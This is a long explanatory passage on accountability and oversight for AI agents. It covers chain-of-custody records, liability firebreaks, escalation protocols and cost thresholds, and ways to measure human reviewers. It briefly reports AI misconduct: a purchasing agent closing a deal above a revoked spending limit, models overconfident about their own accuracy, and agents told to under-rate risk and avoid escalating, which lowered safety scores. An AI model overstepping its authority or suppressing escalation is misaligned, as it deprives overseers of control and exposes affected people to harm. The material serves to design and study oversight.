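Who gets the shares is also a problem, because two of the three members of the lender's loop are software. Even with Λ at 0.60, which poses no problem under the theorem, the reviewer can take at most 0.40, leaving at least 0.60 with agents that no forum can question. The managers who chose those agents and let them adapt get no share because they are outside the loop. As with the approval trees, starting the analysis too late can make it seem that nobody is left to hold accountable.

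### Audits at a fixed level of autonomy

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no added transparency, explanation or auditing can solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. This follows largely from how they define autonomy. If the document agent has to show the reviewer which months it has read, the reviewer shares more of the information behind the summary, so the agent's epistemic autonomy falls, perhaps from 0.80 to 0.60. Λ then falls to 0.54, and the three members can take up to 1.38. The agent can still do everything it could before, but the change counts as a cut in autonomy under the theorem. Requiring a person's approval for more of its actions would count as a cut too. The condition that autonomy stay "at a fixed level" therefore excludes most useful oversight of a running system.

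The conclusion is more convincing for an audit trail that people read only after the decision, because it cannot change what the reviewer could have foreseen beforehand. Reading it can still help people foresee later errors. If the logs show that pages go missing every week, people can predict next month's wrong refusal.

Accountability in Bovens's sense can also apply in full to several parties at once. The lender, the document firm and the extraction firm can each owe a full explanation of what they did, and one firm's explanation does not reduce what the others owe.

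### Axioms the law already gives up

The theorem shows that any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three: the agents are highly autonomous, each party's share of responsibility is limited by its causal role and foresight, and the shares add up to full responsibility. Liability rules often relax or drop the second condition.

| Rule | Axiom it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
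| Strict liability | Foreseeability | The lender pays for a wrong refusal that nobody could have predicted |
| Vicarious liability | Attributability, and with it foreseeability | The lender pays for the reviewer's wrong without having contributed to it |
| Joint and several liability | Completeness in its exact form, and often foreseeability | The electrician can claim the whole loss from either the lender or the document firm |

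These rules may not cover a refused loan, depending on the country and the claim, but they show that a legal system can make someone pay without first working out fair shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga correctly cite joint and several liability as evidence that the law rejects leaving responsibility unassigned, but the law does this by making each defendant liable for the whole, so the shares add up to more than 1. They also suggest assigning responsibility to groups instead of individuals, but leave the details to a later paper.

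Solozobov notes that strict liability also requires less evidence. The electrician would have to show what the system did and what harm followed, but not what authority each agent had or why it acted.

### Chain of custody

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, starts from how firms handle subcontractors. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. When C's work fails, A claims compensation from B. B cannot avoid liability by blaming C, but it can claim from C in turn. The lender would claim from the document firm, and the document firm would claim from the extraction firm.

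For this to work, the firms need a chain of custody, a tamper-proof record of who delegated what to whom. The lender cannot inspect every agent down the chain, so each firm checks the agent directly below its own and signs a report for the firm above. The lender then only has to judge whether the document firm checks well. Permissions narrow at each handover, so the extraction agent could read the 24 pages but nothing else in the electrician's file.

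In the lender's case, the signed report would show that the extraction firm was involved, but it might not show that the winter months were missing. The sample report in the proposal contains a note that the task is complete, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing resources used. By coincidence, 21 out of 24 pages is also about 0.87. A lender would probably accept that score. A list of the months covered would have exposed the error. The lender could still hold the document firm to what it signed.

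Reid and colleagues recommend logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received. An entry such as "no table for December, assumed no income" would show an investigator where the fault occurred. Separate software should check these entries, as it should any agent's account of itself, here by comparing the number of scans with the number of tables.

### Liability firebreaks

Even with good records, a customer cannot be expected to audit an agent several handovers away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points set in advance by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further down the chain or stop and get new authorization from the person it works for. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to undo. In practice, the agent's operator would have to accept the liability.

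The impossibility theorem no longer applies if an operator accepts all downstream liability or if an agent stops for a person's approval. The first option gives up the foreseeability axiom, because the operator will answer for mistakes it could not have predicted. The second makes the agent less autonomous.

If the document firm accepts liability for everything below it, the lender no longer has to prove which firm lost the winter pages. But the lender has lost only the profit on one loan, while the electrician may have lost a contract because they had no van. The electrician has no agreement with the document firm and has probably never heard of it. The outermost firebreak therefore has to be at the lender, which should answer to applicants for the whole chain and recover what it can from its suppliers. Some of the cost would probably stay with the lender, because a small supplier may promise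 more than it can pay and a dominant one may refuse to accept liability.

A lender that has recovered its money also has little reason to ask what went wrong, so the same failure may affect the next applicant. The contract should therefore require the document firm to use the chain of custody to explain the failure, as well as pay for it.

If the document agent had stopped, the lender's staff could have asked the electrician for clearer scans, and the wrong refusal would not have happened. But the agent treated the gap as a fact about the business, so a rule to stop when in doubt would not have stopped it. A fixed check that stops the process when 24 scans produce 21 tables would have caught the problem. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people asked for too many approvals start granting them without looking, so the lender could not stop the process for every small discrepancy. They have not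 tested firebreaks, and the right number of stops is unknown.

Ash had also stopped for approval, and got it from Natalie. New authority has to come from someone with power over what is at stake, and the agent needs a way to verify that power without relying on the person's word. Authority can also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent, having checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new one. Its records would contain a genuine authorisation that no longer applied. The lender's software should therefore check that it still has authority and that the file is complete immediately before it sends a refusal letter.

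## When a decision should be escalated and who then owns it

An AI agent that finds three months of accounts missing can stop and ask for help. But the request may go to an inbox nobody reads, or to two people who each assume the other will handle it. An escalation protocol has to specify in advance who will handle such requests and who will be accountable for the resulting decisions.

### Six parts of an escalation protocol

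The table sets out an invented protocol for the lender's original system, in which a model scores applications and a reviewer checks its refusals. Escalated files go to an underwriter who can independently grant or refuse a loan.

| Part | Entry for the lender | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A score within 10 points of the threshold, or a reviewer's doubt | The electrician's 612 goes through as a routine refusal |
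| Recipient | The underwriter on duty, by name, with a named deputy | Two people get the file and each leaves it to the other |
| Information | The accounts, the score, the reason for doubt and the decision needed | The underwriter sees only "irregular income" and confirms the refusal |
| Deadline | Two working days | The file waits while the electrician loses a contract |
| Default | No refusal letter goes out, and the head of lending gets the file | Silence becomes a refusal that nobody decided on |
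| Transfer of ownership | When the underwriter accepts the file | The reviewer thinks the file has gone and the underwriter doesn't know it has come |

*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from AI agents to people, has an agent ask for help when its confidence in its next action is too low, when the action can't be undone, or when it is going round in circles or has used up its allowed steps. These triggers might not have caught the electrician's refusal, because a model can be confident about a kind of borrower it has rarely seen, and a lender can reverse a refusal. The lender therefore also needs triggers for its own weak spots, such as applicants with uneven incomes, and one for new kinds of events, as the Medicare breach was.

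Hospitals have long had to get worrying test results to a clinician who will act on them. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*, a review, describes a study in which notifying two clinicians of an abnormal result led to less follow-up than notifying one. The review attributes this to each clinician believing the other would deal with it, which is a simple case of diffusion of responsibility. Follow-up improved when the radiologist also phoned.

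Relying on a single recipient can also fail when that person is away. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes biopsy results in the US veterans' health system that went to a clinician on maternity leave, whose inbox nobody had been assigned to cover. The lender should therefore have one recipient at a time and a deputy who takes over when that person is away, rather than sharing the task with them.

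The message should give the reason for the escalation, the context and what the recipient needs to do, the three items in the packet that an agent sends under *A2H*. Even a clear request can fail, as in another of the veterans' cases, where a clinician signed off a note asking for a correction to an order but never made the correction. The software should keep an escalation open until someone has made the decision, even if they have already opened the message.

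When setting up escalation, it is easy to forget a deadline for the response and a default if none comes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until a higher authority responds. This is sensible when an agent is trying to move money, because the money stays where it is in the meantime. But for someone waiting for a loan, never getting an answer is much the same as being refused. In a randomised trial described in *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, researchers looked for delays in following up patients and emailed the clinician, then telephoned, and then told the clinical directors. Patients got more timely follow-up, but some clinicians didn't respond, which weakened the effect and made the back-up steps necessary.

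The right default for a case that gets no reply depends on which mistake is worse, as in an approval chain. Whoever chooses the default decides those cases in advance and should have to defend that choice. The record also has to show that the default applied. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) requires a deliberate "I should not decide this" to look different in the record from silence, a timeout or a failure. Otherwise an investigator could mistake a reviewer who was away for one who had declined to judge.

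Under the same protocol, a handoff takes effect when the recipient accepts it. Until then the sender still owns the case and has to chase it. This is better than transferring ownership when the message is sent, which would let senders drop a problem before anyone else had taken it on. But recipients could avoid ownership by never accepting, so they should also have to explain missed deadlines. Many organisations lack such rules. *The rules of actionable reporting* cites a poll of 96 delegates at a 2026 radiology congress, 45 per cent of whom had no formal policy for alerting the doctor who requested the scan. The article recommends a conversation for urgent findings, if only to confirm that the doctor has seen the report.

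### When a review is worth its cost

Nobody can review every decision, so the lender has to decide how doubtful one must be before it goes to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold from two costs. A review costs *c*ᵣ, whatever the reviewer finds, and a wrong decision that goes ahead costs a larger amount, *c*ₑ. They assume that a correct decision that goes ahead costs nothing and that the reviewer always gets the answer right.

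Let *p* be the probability that the system's decision is right.

1. If the decision goes ahead without review, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ.
2. If the system escalates it, the cost is *c*ᵣ.
3. Escalation is cheaper when *c*ᵣ < (1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ.
4. Dividing by *c*ₑ and rearranging gives *p* < 1 − *c*ᵣ/*c*ₑ.

If a review costs £20 and a wrong refusal costs £400, a refusal is worth escalating when the probability that it is right is below 1 − 20/400 = 0.95. A refusal that is 97 per cent likely to be right has an expected cost of 0.03 × £400 = £12, so it is cheaper to let it stand. At 90 per cent the expected cost is £40, so the £20 review is worthwhile.

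The system has to estimate *p*, and its estimate may be too high. Suppose the estimate is always 0.05 too high. The system escalates when its estimate is below 0.95, so it escalates only when the true probability is below 0.90. Decisions with a true probability between 0.90 and 0.95 therefore go ahead when they should have gone to a person. If 1,000 refusals are spread evenly over that range, about 75 are wrong and cost £30,000, whereas reviewing all 1,000 would have cost £20,000.

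Underconfidence of the same size makes the lender pay for reviews of many sound refusals, because a system that subtracts 0.05 from its confidence estimate escalates every decision that isn't certain to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as the error in the estimate grows in either direction.

The lender also needs to justify the £400. It might cover only the lender's lost profit and leave out the electrician's larger loss. If the full cost of a wrong refusal is £2,000, the threshold rises to 0.99. Someone at the lender has to choose whose losses count, and that person also accepts that some wrong refusals will go out without review. The audit trail should include this choice and the reasons for it, as it should for the credit threshold of 620.

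### If reviewers miss errors

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human answer as correct by definition. Suppose instead, in a calculation that is not in their paper, that reviewers correct only 60 per cent of the wrong decisions they see and never overturn a correct one. Escalating then costs £20 plus the expected cost of the errors they leave uncorrected, which is 0.4 × (1 − *p*) × £400.

Escalation is now cheaper when

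20 + 160 × (1 − *p*) < 400 × (1 − *p*),

which means that 1 − *p* must be greater than 20/240. The threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.917. A refusal with a 93 per cent chance of being right shows the difference. Letting it through costs £28 on average. A perfect reviewer would cost £20, but this one costs £20 + 0.4 × £28 = £31.20. If reviewers also overturned some correct decisions, the threshold would be lower still.

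In general, if reviewers correct a share *r* of errors, the threshold is 1 − *c*ᵣ/(*r* × *c*ₑ). The 60 per cent is an assumption, and the lender would have to measure what share of errors its own reviewers correct.

The worse reviewers are, the fewer cases the formula sends them. If they caught only one error in 20, the threshold would be zero and the lender would save money by abolishing review. But reviewers may be ineffective because the lender allows them only six minutes a file. Before the lender escalates less because of poor results, it should find out whether more time or better information would improve them.

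### Eight models and their thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested when language models choose to escalate. They gave eight models cases from records of real decisions. The models predicted, for example, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve an application or which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case usually came with a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be, such as "91% of applications were approved" for credit scores above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its answer or escalate to a person.

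They varied the accuracy in the hints to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The lowest was 53 per cent, for GPT-5-mini. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100 per cent, so even a perfectly accurate hint would not have brought their estimated escalation rate down to half. Related models also differed widely. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91 per cent, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's, and two models in the Qwen3.5 family were 25 points apart.

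None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic test did not mention costs. But a lender that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would probably see far fewer cases reach its staff, even though no one had decided to escalate less. The lender should treat a new model as a change to the escalation rule and have someone approve it.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66 per cent). Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate was 80 per cent overall, close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent, but it was up to 38 points too low for some loan cases and up to 27 points too high for some content moderation cases. These estimates are indirect,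 since nobody asked the models how confident they were.

In the next experiment, the right threshold was 75 per cent, because a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of an escalation. The table shows how often two models made the choice with the lower expected penalty.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
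| Given more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training. Without the hint, however, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. Its choices were right about 84 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 to 68 per cent when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. The training had not taught the model to estimate its own accuracy, which is the harder task for a lender whose model has seen few self-employed borrowers.

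In the loan cases, the model counted as right if it predicted the original lender's decision, regardless of whether the borrower would have repaid. If the lender had often refused self-employed people unfairly, a model that did the same would appear accurate, and nothing would prompt it to escalate.

Agents also have to notice missing information partway through a task, when no one has given them an accuracy figure. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 software and database tasks, each missing three to five pieces of necessary information. Agents can question a simulated human, who answers only questions about those gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3 per cent when it had to ask. It discovered about 61 per cent of the gaps, while GPT-5.4 discovered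 only 23 per cent of them. Of the questions Claude asked, 54 per cent were relevant. No model solved more than 9.4 per cent of the software tasks when it had to ask.

These success rates understate the quality of the models' questions, because an agent failed a task if it missed a single gap. The models also date from early 2026. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, reports that training raised a smaller model's score for asking good questions by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software, which suggests that it had learned something general about when to ask.

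### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Some designers put more AI agents between the first agent and a person. *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), copies the way a nurse passes a difficult case to a physician, who may pass it to a specialist. AI agents play all three roles, and the system works as follows:

1. A recruiting agent reads the medical case and lists the expertise it needs. A routing agent assigns each expert to one of three tiers.
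2. The agents in the lowest occupied tier assess the case. Each returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. They can also discuss the case and try to agree.
3. If any one of them recommends escalation, or the group does, the case becomes a candidate for the next tier.
4. The agents in the next tier discuss it with those below and either accept or refuse it. If they accept, they assess it in the same way.
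5. If they refuse, the case returns to the lower tier with feedback and goes no higher.
6. A separate agent reads all the opinions and discussions and makes the final recommendation. The system can also ask for a human to review the case.

Unusually, the upper tier can refuse cases sent to it. This protects specialists from trivial cases and gives the lower tier a chance to learn which ones it could have settled alone. In the tests, the second tier accepted 85.0 per cent of the cases sent to it and the third accepted 70.1 per cent. These rates alone don't establish whether the refusals were right.

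Letting an upper tier refuse escalated cases can also reopen an accountability gap. If the lender's underwriter could send a file back, it would return to a reviewer who has no power to grant a loan. The loan denial would then stand by default, even though the reviewer doubted it and the underwriter never considered that doubt. An upper tier should therefore be able to refuse a case only if the lower tier has the authority to decide it. Otherwise, declining the case should count as a decision that the upper tier has to explain.

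Kim and colleagues tested the system on five sets of healthcare safety questions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored highest on all five. Across the models they tried, they count it as best on four of the five. The table gives the Gemini results for the four tests scored out of 100.

| Test | Tiered system | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to realistic but risky medical prompts | 64.6 | 60.6 |
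| Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Ethical choices in medical triage | 62.0 | 57.1 |
| Resistance to misleading images | 90.3 | 89.2 |

On the fifth, which scores responses to harmful medical requests from 1 to 5, the lead was 0.04. The paper's text describes low scores here as safer, but its tables treat high scores as better. Most of the leads are also small compared with the variation between runs. The results support a modest advantage for tiers, especially in triage.

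Kim and colleagues found that the lowest tier of the chain mattered most, since safety scores fell furthest when they removed its agents. Putting the strongest models in that tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, while putting them at the top was less safe. An expert at the top can't help with a case that nobody below recognised as difficult. Yet organisations often have their least experienced staff review cases first.

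The system escalated cases to human review more often when its agents were confident than when they were unsure. Above about 90 per cent confidence, most of the escalated cases were ones it had rated as high or critical risk. This fits the cost formula. If a mistake costs £20,000 and a review costs £20, the confidence threshold for escalation is 0.999, so even a very confident agent should escalate.

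Kim and colleagues also ran a study with six doctors and 20 triage cases. The system alone chose correctly in eight cases (40 per cent), and the doctors alone averaged 51.8 per cent. With the doctors' feedback, the system got 12 right (60 per cent), and none of its correct answers became wrong, but this is an improvement of only four cases. The doctors agreed moderately about whether human review was necessary, hardly at all about whether the system's recommendations were appropriate, and not at all about how far to trust it on safety.

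All these results are safety scores, which measure whether the answers improved but not whether anyone could be held accountable for them. A hospital using such a system would have records of who escalated what, which could help an investigation. But it would still have to decide which doctor or manager must explain a bad recommendation, including one that the upper tier never considered because it refused the case.

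### Handovers at Alibaba

Evidence from real work is rarer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a field experiment on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. In August 2024 the company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled simple enquiries, while the other 345 continued to handle all enquiries themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which about 6 per cent were simple enough for the AI. The supervisors still handled the rest of their chats themselves, and workers typically had about three chats open at once.

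Supervisors could take over from the AI at any time. Monitoring software also transferred a chat if the customer wanted something the AI couldn't do, or seemed frustrated or doubtful about the service. In either case, the worker was fully responsible for completing the chat. It was therefore much clearer than in most organisations who took over and when.

Across all chats the AI was eligible to handle, supervised AI service cut the average duration by about 15 per cent compared with human service, but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The number of customers who came back about the same problem within a week did not clearly change. Ratings for the supervisors' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the supervisors could give those customers more attention.

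Wang and colleagues then compared each kind of AI chat with similar chats that a person handled from the start. They report differences in duration as logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software transferred the chat for a technical reason | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
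| Software transferred the chat because of the customer's emotions | 954 | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker chose to take over | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

Workers who took over a chat made up for abilities the AI lacked, though this took some time, but they mostly could not make up for the AI having already annoyed the customer. Transfers for emotional reasons tended to come late in the chat, after bad feeling had built up, while workers who took over on their own initiative did so earlier.

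The workers also put less effort into the late cases. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in each of the other two kinds of handover. They asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions and took the initiative less often, as rated by a language model. They were about as empathetic as in other handovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because they thought these chats could not be saved. This is plausible, but some of the difference may be because the AI had already asked the obvious questions and used the standard replies.

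Pay may also have contributed. Workers got a quality-based bonus for other chats, but Wang and colleagues say pay for AI-eligible chats depended only on volume. That gave supervisors little financial reason to help an angry customer. But it can't explain why they tried harder in technical cases, because the same pay rule applied there.

The figures for emotional transfers probably exaggerate the harm. The company assigned workers at random, but which customers became angry was not random. Wang and colleagues matched chats on factors including the type of problem, the customer's first message and the worker's record. But the comparison chats include customers who stayed calm throughout, whereas every chat in the emotional group had gone badly enough to set off an alarm. Also, only about 17 per cent of all chats received a rating. The experiment gives strong evidence that the AI service lowered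 ratings overall, but weaker evidence that an earlier handover would have prevented the drop.

Even so, a protocol should escalate a case before it is nearly lost. The lender could pass a complaint to a person at the first sign of confusion, before the electrician has explained the same accounts to a chatbot four times. The lender should also record the state of the case at the handover. A worker who accepts full responsibility for finishing a chat has not accepted responsibility for the earlier ten minutes that ruined it, but a manager who looks only at the final rating could easily blame the worker for them, putting the worker in a moral crumple zone.

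### Too many alarms

Earlier triggers bring in more cases, many of which will not need a person. In the study of delayed diagnoses among US veterans, one clinician received more than 100 notifications a day and missed test results. Another, covering for colleagues, received more than 200 in one day and missed an abnormal result. In focus groups reported in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, primary care providers described large numbers of alerts unrelated to abnormal results, many of them apparently unnecessary.

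The cost formula leaves out this effect because it treats each decision separately. Each escalated case leaves reviewers less attention for the others, so *r*, the share of errors they correct, depends on how many cases they get. If more escalations cut *r* from 60 to 30 per cent, the threshold in the example drops from 0.917 to 0.833. The lender would then save money by escalating fewer cases, and reviewers would catch more of the errors in the cases they received. The lender should therefore escalate only as many cases as its underwriters can read properly in a day, choosing the most doubtful or most serious.

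If the lender escalates only as many cases as its underwriters can read, some doubtful cases get no review. The lender could hire more underwriters, approve the borderline applicants or accept the errors, and any of these might be reasonable. It should not send 200 files to someone who can read 30 and record all 200 as "escalated", because 170 decisions would then appear to have an owner when nobody had considered them.

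Merging duplicates and removing alarms that never lead to a change would help, as would keeping urgent cases out of the ordinary queue. But the lender should check a sample of what it filters out, since a trigger that looks useless may be the only one that catches a rare mistake.

### Reluctance and blame

When people decide whether to escalate, they weigh their own costs rather than the organisation's. As a rough illustration, applying the same formula to a reviewer's private costs helps explain two opposite kinds of bad behaviour.

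Suppose the reviewer finds raising a doubt as unpleasant as losing £30, because the manager dislikes interruptions. They find a wrong refusal only as bad as losing £40, because hardly any come to light. The reviewer will then speak up only if they think the refusal has less than a 0.25 chance of being right (1 − 30/40), although based on the lender's costs the threshold should be 0.95. The former deputy secretary in the Robodebt affair, who knew of the legal problem but lacked the courage to raise it, may have faced the same calculation with much more at stake.

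AI agents can also be reluctant to escalate if told to be. Kim and colleagues added agents with instructions to rate risks as low and escalate only when absolutely necessary. Safety scores fell as the number of these agents grew, though the tiered system held up better than two alternatives. A company could accidentally produce the same effect by rewarding agents for finishing tasks without help.

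Automatic triggers make escalation easier because the reviewer doesn't have to accuse anyone of a mistake. For example, a rule might send every score within 10 points of the threshold to the underwriter. People also need a way to raise doubts that no rule covers without going through their own manager. Colleen Taylor used such a route during Robodebt, but the office that received her complaint passed it to the managers it was about. Such complaints should therefore go to someone who did not make the decision and whose bonus does not depend on it.

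If escalating has no downside for the reviewer and they expect blame for any mistake, their private threshold is 1, and their safest course is to escalate everything. The underwriter then gets every file, marked "please advise", and the reviewer can say after any disaster that they had raised the case. Escalation becomes a way to shift blame, possibly to someone with less time and less knowledge of the case.

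Requiring the sender to recommend a decision makes this harder, since a reviewer who has to write "grant the loan, because the accounts show steady profit over two years" must have read the accounts. Accepting a case should also transfer only the decisions that come after it. The sender still has to answer for what they did before, including what they left out. For the lender, the division could look like this:

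| What went wrong | Who should have to explain it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer left out the bank statements | The reviewer |
| The underwriter accepted the complete file and wrongly refused the loan | The underwriter |
| The underwriter ignored the file until the deadline passed | The underwriter for the silence, and the head of lending for what happened next |
| The underwriter returned the file to a reviewer who could not grant a loan | The underwriter, and whoever wrote a rule that allowed it |
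| An automatic default sent a refusal letter | Whoever approved the default |
| Far more files arrived than the underwriter could read | Whoever set the triggers and the number of staff |

The last two rows lead to senior people who may never have seen the electrician's file. They neither sent nor received an escalation, so a protocol that lists only senders and recipients would leave them out. The lender should record who approved each trigger, deadline and default, and send that person monthly figures on late replies and returned files.

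## How to measure whether oversight works

Even if the lender records every refusal and escalates every doubtful file on time, its reviewers might still miss most of the wrong refusals. To find out whether they do, the lender has to decide what its reviewers should achieve and test whether they achieve it.

### Three aims and a separate question

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as Uber's safety driver was supposed to do. An organisation can measure how often people take over when they need to, how quickly they do so and whether the result is safe.

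The second is error detection, which means noticing bad output and deciding whether to override it. This is the job of the lender's reviewer, and measuring it requires counting both the errors the reviewer catches and the sound decisions they overturn. The third is synergy, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. To measure that, the lender would need results on comparable cases for the model alone, people alone and both together.

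Success at one aim doesn't guarantee success at the others. A driver may take over smoothly whenever the software disengages, but fail to notice when it misreads the road with high confidence. A reviewer may correct many errors but change even more correct decisions to wrong ones.

Accountability is separate from these aims. If a reviewer catches 48 of 50 wrong refusals, error detection is working well, but the other two applicants may have nobody they can hold to account. A lender with excellent records and a named person responsible for decisions may still have to explain all 50 because its reviewer caught none. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. The lender therefore needs to measure error detection and accountability separately.

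### Two reviewers who override equally often

Overrides are easy to count because the software logs them, but the count is a poor guide to how well reviewers perform. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check all 1,000 and override 50. Their counts are the same even if one reviewer overrode all 50 wrong decisions and the other overrode 50 correct ones.

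| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 10% |
| Sound decisions overridden | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 90 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that the reviewer overrides. Neither is enough alone, because a reviewer who overrides everything has a perfect hit rate.

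The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") combines them. It comes from signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also use to describe monitoring. The theory assumes that every decision looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who overrides those above a certain level of suspicion. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, each spread out in a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

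*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0. For reviewer A, this gives 0.84 − (−2.31) = 3.15. For reviewer B, it gives −1.28 − (−1.67) = 0.39. A reviewer who can't tell wrong decisions from sound ones scores 0, so B is only slightly better than someone who overrides files at random.

Telling B to object more often would not help much. To catch half of the errors with the same d′, B would also have to overturn about 35 per cent of the sound decisions, or about 330.

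The last row of the table counts every override of a sound decision as a mistake. The model alone would have made 50 mistakes. Reviewer A leaves 10 of them and adds 10, while B leaves 45 and adds 45. The lender would have made fewer mistakes without B, even though B's override rate matches the model's error rate.

A low d′ doesn't prove that the reviewer is at fault. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The electrician's reviewer never had information about the training data, and a more skilled reviewer wouldn't have had it either. The measure also treats all errors as equally serious, so the lender should report the worst ones separately.

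People can also override an AI often without preventing the harm they are worried about. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended partly on how well an applicant they chose had done in an earlier task. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

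Even when one applicant had a clearly better AI grade, participants picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. They tended to favour women without AI but favoured men with the generic AI, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Most would also have earned more by following either AI every time. The tasks were artificial, but they show how a bank could have a very high override rate together with discriminatory results and worse decisions.

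### Planting errors

Calculating the figures for reviewers A and B requires knowing which 50 decisions are wrong. The lender doesn't know this, since it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It can still test reviewers by quietly mixing in files for which it already knows the right answer.

Airports have tested baggage screeners for decades with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an American system with nearly 2,400 such images. If the screener missed one, the system stopped the conveyor belt and displayed an instruction to search the bag.

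*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screeners who detect more planted images also find more real prohibited items. It compared screeners' results on planted images with about 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real items past the checkpoint. The data covered 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

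Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones. In earlier research at one airport, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Tests with planted items are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or one year with another, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

Small tests also give imprecise results. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the hit rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from roughly 70 to 97 per cent. If the reviewer catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85 and 93 per cent. A reviewer who reads 70 files a day, 3 per cent of them planted, would see 20 planted files in two working weeks and 200 in about 19 weeks.

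The airport needed about 100 images per screener before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Later it needed 189, because most screeners were finding nearly everything and their scores had become too similar. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80 per cent when the result has consequences for an individual. By that standard, the lender should not discipline anyone based on results from 20 planted files.

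Tests of AI reviewers offer some guidance on how to test oversight. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used four versions of each scientific paper: a clean one and three with planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. The clean copies reveal false alarms, which the airport data did not include. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information.

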